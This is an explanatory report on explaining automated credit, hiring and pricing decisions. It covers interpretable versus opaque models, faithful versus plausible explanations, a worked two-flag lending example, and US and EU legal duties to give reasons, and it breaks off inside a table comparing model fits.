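# Explaining automated decisions in credit, hiring and pricing: the cost in accuracy and how auditors test the explanations

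## What counts as an explanation of an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that a computer model makes, or almost entirely makes, without a person weighing the case, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, reaches a job interview or pays more for insurance. Lenders have the longest experience with such decisions. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), credit scoring began in the late 1950s at large retail stores and finance companies, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest US banks and card issuers used it. The principle is still to fit a formula to records of past borrowers, including who defaulted, and use it to estimate a new applicant's risk of default.

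People rejected by an automated system want to know why, and laws in Europe and the United States require companies to give them some explanation. How good an explanation a company can give depends on the kind of model it uses and on what the person wants to do with the explanation.

### How a scorecard turns an application into a score

The traditional credit model is a points scorecard, a lookup table that lists a few facts about the applicant, which lenders call characteristics, and assigns points to each possible value. The score is the sum of the applicant's points. A typical model has eight to fifteen characteristics, according to the Federal Reserve Board. In an invented example from *About Credit Scorecards*, part of the software maker MathWorks' documentation, a 31-year-old customer with an income of $52,000 receives 25 points for age and 28 for income, and the remaining characteristics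 bring the total to 238.

The points come from past defaults. Modellers divide each characteristic into ranges and compute a "weight of evidence" for each range. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) defines this as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share of repayers who fall in the range to the share of defaulters who do. Suppose 10% of past repayers, but 30% of past defaulters, had used more than nine-tenths of their card limits. The weight of evidence for that range is ln(0.10/0.30), or −1.10. A logistic regression, a standard method that predicts the logarithm of the odds of repayment (the log-odds), then gives each characteristic a multiplier that allows for its overlap with the others. If the multiplier is 0.8 and one unit of log-odds equals 30 points, an applicant in that range loses 26 points.

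That figure is exact. Nobody has to estimate how much the card balances mattered to the score, because the 26 points are a term in a sum and no other term alters them. (The exactness holds for points, not for probabilities. The same 26 points raise a default risk of 2% to about 4.7%, and a risk of 50% to about 71%.)

The drawback of this tidiness is that a given answer earns the same points whatever else is in the file. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that using 85% of the available credit gets the same weight of evidence whether the applicant has a fifteen-year file with no missed payment or a two-year file with recent arrears. A loan officer would probably want to treat those two applicants differently.

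A model is interpretable if a person can read the exact reason for each output from the model's own structure. Scorecards qualify, and so do short decision trees, which sort applicants through a few yes-or-no questions. What makes a model readable depends on the data. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that using few inputs helps with tables of data, but using only a few pixels would not make a model of photographs easier to understand. For tables, they generally prefer models whose entire calculation a person can follow to those a person can follow only in part.

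### Models without readable parts

An opaque model is one too complex for a person to read. The usual example in lending is gradient-boosted trees, a model made of several hundred small decision trees, each of which adds a correction to the running total from the trees before it. This lets the effect of card balances vary with the length of the credit file and the payment history, which the scorecard did not allow. But balances may appear in dozens of trees, combined with different variables each time, so no single line of the model shows their full contribution. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) observe in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that a bank with such a model has no coefficient to report when it must give a reason.

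The bank could print all of the model's several hundred trees, but that would do little to help a reader understand it. Secrecy is a separate problem, which disclosure would solve. People often confuse the two, and Rudin and colleagues call a model a black box if it has either problem. Their example of a secret model is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It can use more than 130 variables, but it seems to be no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses a couple of them.

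The best-known tabular foundation model, TabPFN, is a neural network pretrained on large collections of synthetic tables. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) describes how it predicts on a new dataset in a single pass, without training on that dataset. A lender would give it the table of past borrowers and the new applicant's row, and it would return a risk estimate. The lender then has no formula fitted to its own borrowers to inspect, and the output depends on the table supplied as well as on the network. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found signs of structured calculation inside the network, but it also warns that the usual rankings of which inputs mattered do not reveal the mechanism that produced the decision.

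Language models, which employers can use to read CVs, are even harder to explain. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, says that these models perform billions of computations for each word they write and that their strategies are inscrutable even to their developers.

Companies hope to gain accuracy in exchange. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends on who is in the sample as well as on the model. Rudin and colleagues cite an example from fertility medicine in which many obvious cases inflated the reported AUC, since almost any model ranks obvious cases correctly.

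### Explanations computed afterwards

A company that keeps an opaque model can attach a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output. Some methods, most famously SHAP and LIME, give each input a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. Others search for a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have reversed the decision.

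An explanation can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the whole model. Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO credit score, has published a global explanation for decades. According to figures quoted by the Federal Reserve Board, payment history accounts for about 35% of the score's predictive accuracy, indebtedness for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and types of credit and new credit for about 10% each. Someone with a spotless payment record and a low score learns almost nothing from this, because the largest factor across the population may have played no part in their case.

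### Faithful and plausible reasons

A lender's model might rate a young woman a high risk because her oldest account is eight months old. The model never received her income, but the lender writes to her that her income is too low for the loan. Her wage is modest, so the reason would sound right even to a loan officer. She takes a second job, applies again and is refused again.

The letter was plausible but not faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. If developers train a text generator on explanations people have written, it will produce convincing prose with no guarantee that it matches the model. The paper gives the example of a judge who reads such an explanation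 beside a prediction of reoffending and takes it for the model's reasoning, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case of all. That seems correct, because a reader who might question an odd-looking reason will let a false one pass if it looks sensible.

Faithful reasons can sound absurd. Darapaneni and colleagues recount a well-known case in which an interpretable model of pneumonia deaths contained the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk. The model did use this rule. Doctors had treated asthmatic patients aggressively, so fewer of them died, and the data included the outcomes but not the reason for them. Because people could read the rule, they could see that it was unsafe to act on, whereas an explanation altered to fit medical intuition would have hidden it.

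The distinction is pressing for language models because they will write out a reason for anything. Their step-by-step reasoning often reads like a logical derivation, but *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that it can leave out factors that were critical to the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), drawing on earlier research, warns that readers may rely on such text even when it is wrong. Researchers have no agreed way to check whether an explanation is faithful. They use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as still an open validation problem. Scorecards largely avoid this problem because anyone with the table can add up the points.

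### Four uses, four kinds of information

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) sorts explanations by whether they serve to change a future decision, overturn a past one, or judge whether an institution should use the model at all. Huang and Grote treat correcting factual errors as one ground for overturning a decision, but it requires such different information that it is better treated as a separate purpose.

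Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give the example of Aisha, who applies for a mortgage. The bank's system refuses her because the debt-to-income ratio it has on file is too high, but that ratio is wrong because of a clerk's mistake or out-of-date figures. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error only if it happened to mention the ratio, so the bank would do far better to show her the data it holds. They would also let applicants run the model on corrected values, because some errors make no difference to the outcome. Their other examples of errors are duplicate entries in a credit history and court records that belong to someone with the same name.

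Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong or improper, which a person can do even when the data are accurate. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a discrimination suit over personality tests in hiring. Huang and Grote argue that such a claim needs one particular counterfactual, that he would have got the interview with a better test score. Other counterfactuals may be equally true, such as that he would have got it with more work experience, but give him no grounds for complaint. Discrimination may also appear only when several characteristics are changed together. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Checking every combination of ten suspect characteristics takes 1,023 queries.

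Researchers disagree about how much such evidence proves. Huang and Grote require only that it show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn the decision, and find counterfactuals and LIME too weak for that. Suppose an applicant learns that a nearly identical applicant would have got the loan. If the two should receive the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the other applicant's. Freiesleben and colleagues rely instead on wrong input values, relevant facts that the model never considered, and disagreement among equally well-founded models. Suppose a lender could have ended up with any of ten such models, differing in arbitrary choices made during training, and three of them would approve the applicant. They argue that the chance that a model from this process produces a decision her data don't warrant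 is then at least about 30%. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because triggering a review requires less proof than overturning a decision.

An applicant who accepts the decision as correct but wants the loan next time needs advice on what to change, which researchers call recourse. A counterfactual gives the input values that would have produced approval, but not how to reach them. "If you were three years younger" is useless as advice, though it may be the most valuable explanation for someone contesting the decision. Even a counterfactual about an input the applicant can change may mislead, because inputs move together. A higher income, for instance, tends to bring higher savings.

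Supervisors need to know about the whole model. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), writing for the Financial Stability Institute in *Managing explanations*, define explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, and consider it essential to regulatory compliance and consumer trust. But even if the explanation of each individual decision is faithful, together they can miss what a supervisor most needs to find. Huang and Grote give the example of a model that predicts patients' health costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Each prediction might come with an accurate list of reasons even though the model is predicting the wrong thing.

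### One refusal and three answers

A simple invented example illustrates these questions. A lender's model uses two warning flags. Flag U means high card balances, which the Federal Reserve Board notes may reflect a financial setback. Flag H means a short credit history, which gives little evidence of how the person handles debt. The four combinations of flags are equally common, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is 10% or more.

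| Applicant | Predicted default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither flag | 5% | Approve |
| U only | 5% | Approve |
| H only | 5% | Approve |
| U and H | 25% | Refuse |

If the predictions are right, 400 applicants will include 40 defaulters, 25 of them in the refused group. A randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen repayer 49.5% of the time and the same predicted risk 42.7% of the time. The AUC is therefore 0.71, with each tie counted as half.

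The lender refused an applicant with both flags, U (high card balances) and H (short credit history). Removing either flag lowers the prediction to 5%, so "high card balances" and "short credit history" are equally true explanations of the refusal. But neither flag counts against an applicant by itself, which supports "the combination" as the explanation.

Measuring each flag's share separately gives totals that do not match the flags' combined effect. This applicant's prediction is 20 percentage points higher than that of someone with no flags. Removing either flag lowers it by 20 points, so the two shares add up to 40. Adding either flag to a clean file changes nothing, so by that measure they add up to zero. Sudjianto and Burakov construct a similar case, in which two characteristics are informative only as a pair and the evidence lost by removing each in turn adds up to twice the total.

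The three answers rest on different comparisons. The applicant differs from someone with only H by having U, from someone with only U by having H, and from someone with neither by having both. Sudjianto and Burakov found a similar effect in a simulation with richer data. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the delinquency was the largest factor in the shortfall. When the applicant was compared with those who had more similar delinquencies, and who used 27% of their credit on average, revolving credit use became the largest factor, although the applicant's record and the model had not changed.

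The explanation also depends on the cutoff, because the lender decides by comparing a prediction with it. If the cutoff were 4%, the lender would refuse everyone, and neither flag would explain any refusal, even though the predictions would be unchanged.

The best explanation partly depends on what the applicant wants to do. For advice, U is the better answer, because paying down a card can take only weeks, while a short history lengthens only with time. To catch an error, the applicant needs the recorded value of both flags, since a mistake in either would reverse the outcome. Someone contesting the refusal might challenge H with ten years of rent receipts that weren't included in the model's data. A supervisor needs the whole table. When several reasons are true, the lender can give whichever one suits it. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this practice.

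Some answers are still false. "Low income" is false because income is not an input. An applicant could easily take the bare answer "U" to mean "we refuse people with high card balances", which is also false, because half of the people with that flag get their loan.

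## What must a company tell the person it turned down?

When the example lender refused the applicant with both warning flags, it could truthfully have cited high card balances, a short credit history, or the combination of the two. The law limits that choice less than one might expect. A US lender must name its main reasons for refusing credit. A company in the European Union must explain how it used the person's data to reach the result, and some newer laws require an explanation of the software's role. These laws regulate the explanation but don't ban opaque models. A company that uses an opaque model can meet some of the requirements easily and others only with difficulty.

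### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, also entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send an adverse action notice that either gives the reasons or explains how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that the reasons must be specific, must be the principal ones, and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under Regulation B, a lender cannot just write that the applicant missed a qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards.

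This makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A lender breaks the law if it cites low income as a reason when its model never received the applicant's income, even if the reason sounds plausible. The official commentary on Regulation B also requires lenders to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The duty is otherwise modest. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, "length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even if the lender does not say whether the residence was too short. ECOA does not require the lender to disclose the cutoff or give advice, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The example lender could therefore comply by writing "card balances; length of credit history". Both reasons are accurate, but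 the applicant would not learn that either flag alone would have been harmless, which is probably the most useful fact about this model.

The CFPB's 2023 circular covers lenders that use artificial intelligence but pick their reasons from the checklist on the government's sample form. It says that ticking the closest item does not comply if the model did not use that item. If a lender refuses someone because its model counted their profession against them, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believes that profession matters because of future earnings. Reasons must also be specific. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines based on such signs as shopping at pawn shops and night clubs. A lender that did this today could not simply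 give "purchasing history" as its reason, and would probably have to name the type of establishment or the goods.

In an earlier document, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders cannot use the complexity of their algorithms as an excuse for not giving specific reasons, even when it prevents them from identifying those reasons accurately. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. This is the closest US guidance has come to steering lenders away from opaque models, though it still allowed a model whose explanations the lender could validate.

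The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, in a batch of 67 guidance documents, but lenders' obligations stayed the same. The circulars were policy statements, and the 2023 one included a notice that such documents impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act, Regulation B and its commentary. The changes to Regulation B that the CFPB proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose lending programmes, not the statement of reasons. The rule about checklists also predates the circulars. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeals court faulted a lender for relying on the sample checklist when it told an applicant that his credit references were insufficient.

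State attorneys general, bank regulators and applicants can still enforce the Act, but the explicit warning about approximate explanations is gone. A court could reach the same conclusion from the word "accurately", but someone would first have to bring a case, and the CFPB now seems less likely to do so.

A lender that uses several hundred boosted trees may find it hard to identify the "principal" reasons for a denial. Nearly every input appears in some tree, so the model has "actually scored" nearly all of them, and the lender must work out which mattered most for this applicant. The commentary suggests methods that compare the applicant with other applicants, and it allows other methods that give similar results. Two honest lenders with the same model could therefore use different reference points and list different reasons. The rules allow this, but they don't allow a false reason produced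 by the explanation method.

### Credit reports, premiums and job applications

ECOA applies only to creditors. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers anyone, including employers, landlords and insurers, who takes adverse action because of a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file or a background check. They must tell the person which agency supplied the report and that the person may obtain a copy and dispute its contents. This duty mainly helps people catch errors. It works equally well with any kind of model, because people can check the data without an explanation of the model.

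If the company used a credit score, the FCRA also requires it to disclose the score and the "key factors" behind it, usually no more than four. The CFPB notes that the statute defines these as the factors that adversely affected that person's score, in order of importance. ECOA does not require a ranking. If the example lender's risk estimate counted as a credit score, the lender would have to rank card balances and credit history, even though removing either has exactly the same effect. The two laws also require separate answers, so listing the key factors behind a credit bureau's score does not count as giving the lender's own reasons for refusing the loan.

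The law protects people less when they are offered a worse price than when they are refused. Under ECOA, a borrower who asks for one interest rate and accepts a worse one has no right to the reasons. The FCRA is stricter with insurers, because it treats an increase in any charge for insurance as adverse action. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that even a new customer's first premium can be an increase, if it is higher than what the insurer would have charged without considering the customer's credit score. A customer whose credit record neither raises nor lowers the premium therefore receives no notice, even though someone with a better record would have paid less.

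Neither federal statute requires an employer to explain a rejection if it ranks CVs with software and uses no consumer report. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that relies heavily on an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and to publish a summary. If the tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the summary gives a ratio of 0.8. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, and an employer can pass it with an opaque model because the auditor needs only the model's results. The employer must also tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses, but the law does not require it to tell rejected candidates why the tool scored them as it did.

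### What Colorado and California add

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions in seven fields, including employment, lending and insurance. It applies even when a person makes the final decision, provided the software's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. It also covers worse prices, but only if they are likely to seriously restrict someone's access to the service.

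After an adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it. It must also explain how to request more information about the system and the data, correct mistakes and ask for human review. An employer could satisfy the wording about the software's role without looking inside the model, by writing that its system scored the application at 54 and that the company interviews only people who score 60 or more.

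The duty to give reasons comes from the rules that the state attorney general must adopt under the Act. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft of 11 August, would require companies to state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a reason rests on an inference about the person, the company would have to name the inference and the data behind it. In one example, an employer that rejects someone after inferring their socioeconomic status from their employment history and location would have to disclose both the inference and those two sources.

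An employer with an opaque model might find it very hard to report what the model inferred about an applicant. A neural network that reads CVs can pick up something like social class without anyone defining that variable, which leaves the employer with no recorded inference to report. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, from a law firm that represents employers, warns that a company would not comply if it could not explain the principal reasons for an adverse result. In practice, this would exclude tools whose vendors cannot supply the reasons for individual results, but would still allow an opaque model that came with accurate post-hoc explanations.

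The draft is more lenient than Regulation B on one point. It accepts "credit score and length of employment" as a specific reason, whereas under Regulation B a lender may not simply write that the applicant's score was too low. But the draft also requires the company to disclose the score and identify the data behind it. A federal credit notice satisfies Colorado's rules only if it also contains what Colorado requires, so lenders will need to read both sets of rules. Insurers subject to the state's existing law on insurance algorithms generally count as compliant, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

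The Department of Law issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, but it has not yet issued the final rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the obligations. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

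Crenshaw also objects to the revised draft's presumption that the software's output materially influenced a decision if a reviewer saw the output and the final decision agrees with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a good reviewer may reach the same answer independently. That is true, but the company can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. It seems reasonable to make the company produce that evidence, since the company has it and the rejected applicant does not.

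A lawsuit may delay enforcement. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, report that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the broader AI law that the new Act has since replaced, and that the federal government moved to join the case. Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the resulting court order covers the new Act and any violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the suspension was still in place. If it lasts into January, companies will have a duty that nobody can enforce for now, because the Act does not let individuals sue.

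California's regulations on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a person may ask how the system processed their information to produce its output, including the parameters it used and the output itself. How useful this right is depends on how businesses and regulators interpret it, although it sounds more demanding than a list of principal reasons. A literal list of the parameters in several hundred decision trees would be useless to an applicant.

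The California rules also reach fewer decisions. They apply only where software replaces human decision-making, so they don't cover an employer whose recruiter understands the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. They cover decisions to provide or deny a service but not decisions about its price, and they exclude insurance. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data governed by federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws, which excludes most bank lending. Colorado's Act applies to various kinds of data that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

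### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

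These rights extend beyond credit. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions with significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A price could also qualify if it affected the person seriously enough, but the regulation does not define a threshold.

In December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The bureau then has to explain the score. Before the ruling, lenders and credit bureaus could avoid Article 22, because the bureau could argue that it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision, while the bank could say that it did not know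 how the bureau had calculated the score.

In February 2025, the same court settled what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court had already ruled that the agency broke the GDPR by failing to give meaningful information about the logic involved. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling wanted to know what the agency had to do.

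According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Sending the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible to most people.

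This last point also applies to interpretable models. A lender that sent an applicant its whole scorecard, including the weights of evidence and the logistic regression, would have disclosed everything but still might not have explained the decision. The lender can draw accurate material for an explanation from an interpretable model, but somebody still has to write the explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested one suitable form. A company could tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it suits opaque models well, because the company can change an input, run the model again and report what happens. Nobody needs to read several hundred trees. The example lender could write:

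> We used your card balances and the length of your credit history, and flagged both. Either flag alone would leave our estimate of your default risk at 5%, but together they raise it to 25%. We refuse applications when the estimate is 10% or more.

That letter tells the applicant about the combination, which the US notice could leave out. Such a letter is possible because the model has only two inputs. A model with sixty yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion billion combinations, so the lender has to choose which changes to report and could pick those that make the decision look best. The judgment also describes showing the effect of different inputs as something that "could" be appropriate. A company that reported one convenient counterfactual would have trouble arguing that it had described the procedure it actually applied.

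Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles to SCHUFA in four judgments of 21 October 2026, whose reasons Rijo (2026) quotes at length in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. Each claimant had received a letter in 2023 with their stored data, the scores SCHUFA had sent its customers and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. The letters left unclear how much each type of data contributed to the score, and the parties disagreed about this in court.

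SCHUFA formally won, because the Federal Court set aside the rulings against it and sent the cases back to the appeal court in Dresden, but the court's reasoning was less favourable to it. When the score was decisive in whether a bank or shop accepted a customer, SCHUFA must explain its rating of each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against one another. The judges also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. But they doubted whether the right to an explanation covers SCHUFA's "base score", because SCHUFA calculates it only for consumers and no bank uses it to make decisions.

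How hard it is to explain the weighting depends on the model. A points scorecard uses a few weights that anyone can look up, and SCHUFA has since introduced a score built from twelve criteria. In gradient-boosted trees, the effect of each input depends on the rest of the person's file, so no single set of weights is correct for everyone. A bureau using such a model would have to work out each person's weights with a post-hoc method, then show that the method was right.

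### Who decides what is a trade secret?

Companies often refuse to explain a score, arguing that the explanation would reveal how to copy or manipulate it. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to such information whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in the Dun & Bradstreet case that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. A company that believes an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

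This procedure helps with checking explanations as well as obtaining them. A judge who receives the disputed material can compare it with what the company told the applicant, perhaps with an expert's help. A company that simply asserts secrecy avoids that comparison. Rijo reports that the German judges rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected algorithm. The Dresden court now has to examine each score separately.

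The Colorado General Assembly's Act lets a business make the initial decision to withhold a trade secret, as long as it tells the consumer that it is doing so. The Act does not automatically send the withheld material to a court. Crenshaw wants more protection, and asks Colorado to drop a proposed right to see one's own score or rank because people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. A single score reveals very little about a model with dozens of inputs, although thousands of scores together could reveal a good deal.

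ECOA mostly avoids the conflict between giving reasons and protecting trade secrets. Regulation B makes no exception for trade secrets in the statement of reasons, and lenders have little need for one, because a reason such as "length of credit history" reveals too little for a competitor to rebuild the model.

### Decisions in which a person takes part

The GDPR's strongest rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee seriously reviews an application and makes the decision, Article 22 may not apply, even if the model's estimate carried a lot of weight. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive narrows this gap for ordinary consumer loans, though not for mortgages. Its Article 18(8), which applies from 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data.

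The borrower can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also give their own view and request a review. These rights come from a directive, so they apply through each country's national law. A lender must also tell consumers when automated processing has personalised the price of an offer, but does not have to explain why the offer is expensive.

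Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a similar right for a wider range of decisions. It applies when a company bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants, or price life and health insurance, but not those that price car or home insurance. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A company that uses an opaque model can probably explain the system's role easily. Explaining the main elements is harder, because it is unclear whether they include the factors inside the model or only the steps the company took.

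On its face, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since August 2026, though the date is hard to establish. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in credit and hiring to 2 December 2027, but the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it does not appear to affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

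Two other provisions make the right to an explanation almost unenforceable before December 2027. The rule that classifies credit and hiring systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a company can argue that no such system is legally high-risk yet. If that argument fails, the company can rely on the amended Article 111(2), which exempts high-risk systems already in service before the postponed rules begin to apply on 2 December 2027, unless their design changes significantly from that date. Any system that rejects an applicant before then is already in service, so the text as written gives the applicant nothing to enforce until that date.

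Some applicants will have to wait longer, because a lender that keeps its model unchanged after December 2027 stays exempt. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a vendor that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline may also keep selling units of the same design without additional obligations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even if a newer one would be easier to explain.

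Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR will usually govern fully automated refusals, and the Consumer Credit Directive will govern most consumer loans. Article 86 will probably matter most in hiring, where a recruiter often makes the final choice from a list that software has ranked.

| Duty | Required content | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B: US credit | Specific and accurate principal reasons | In force |
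| FCRA: US credit, jobs, housing and insurance | Source of the consumer report; any credit score used, with its key factors in order | In force |
| New York City Local Law 144: hiring | Notice of the tool and a public bias audit; no individual reasons | Since July 2023 |
| California regulations: mainly hiring | On request, how the system produced its output | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189: hiring, credit and insurance, including some pricing | The decision and the software's role; draft rules add principal reasons | 1 January 2027, subject to the xAI lawsuit |
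| GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22: any significant, solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Since May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8): EU consumer loans | The assessment, including its logic, risks and effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86: credit, hiring, and life and health insurance | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice 2 December 2027, for new or redesigned systems |

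## Why can a duty to explain cost accuracy?

Because these laws allow opaque models, a duty to explain reduces accuracy only if it leads a company to choose a different model, or if applicants change their behaviour once they learn what information the model uses. How much accuracy is lost depends on what the company gives up to make its model readable and on how many past cases are available to train it.

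### Two sources of error

To build a model, a lender picks a class of candidates, such as all scorecards with twelve characteristics or all combinations of 500 small trees, and searches it for the one that best fits its past borrowers. If the lender knew every applicant's true risk, widening the class could never leave it with a less accurate model, because every old candidate would still be available. Readable models are only some of all possible models, so the best readable model may be as accurate as the best model of any kind, but it cannot be more accurate.

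A lender has data on a limited number of past borrowers, and whether each one defaulted was partly luck. A flexible model can fit the luck along with the pattern and so predict badly for new applicants. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) separates two kinds of error. Approximation error is how far the best model in the allowed class falls short of the best possible model. Estimation error is the further loss from picking a worse model in that class, as a lender with limited data usually will. Restricting the class to interpretable models can never lower the approximation error, but it can lower the estimation error by enough to cancel or outweigh any harm. Almost any trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is therefore possible, including none.

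### Simpler models for the example lender

Suppose the example lender's predictions are exactly right and its cutoff is still 10%. It now decides that the only kind of model it can explain is an additive one, which, like a scorecard, adds up a separate effect for each input. Such a model cannot represent an effect that high card balances (U) and a short credit history (H) have only together.

The loss of accuracy depends on how the lender fits the model. Least squares, the textbook method for fitting a straight line, minimises the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. Applicants with U default 15% of the time and those without it 5%, so least squares gives U an effect of 10 percentage points and, by symmetry, gives H the same. The predictions have to average 10%, so they are 0% for applicants with neither U nor H, 10% for those with just one, and 20% for those with both. Logistic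 regression adds up effects on the log-odds instead, and predicts about 2%, 8% and 22% for the same groups.

| Applicant | True risk | Additive, least squares | Additive, logistic | With one interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flag | 5% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| U only | 5% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
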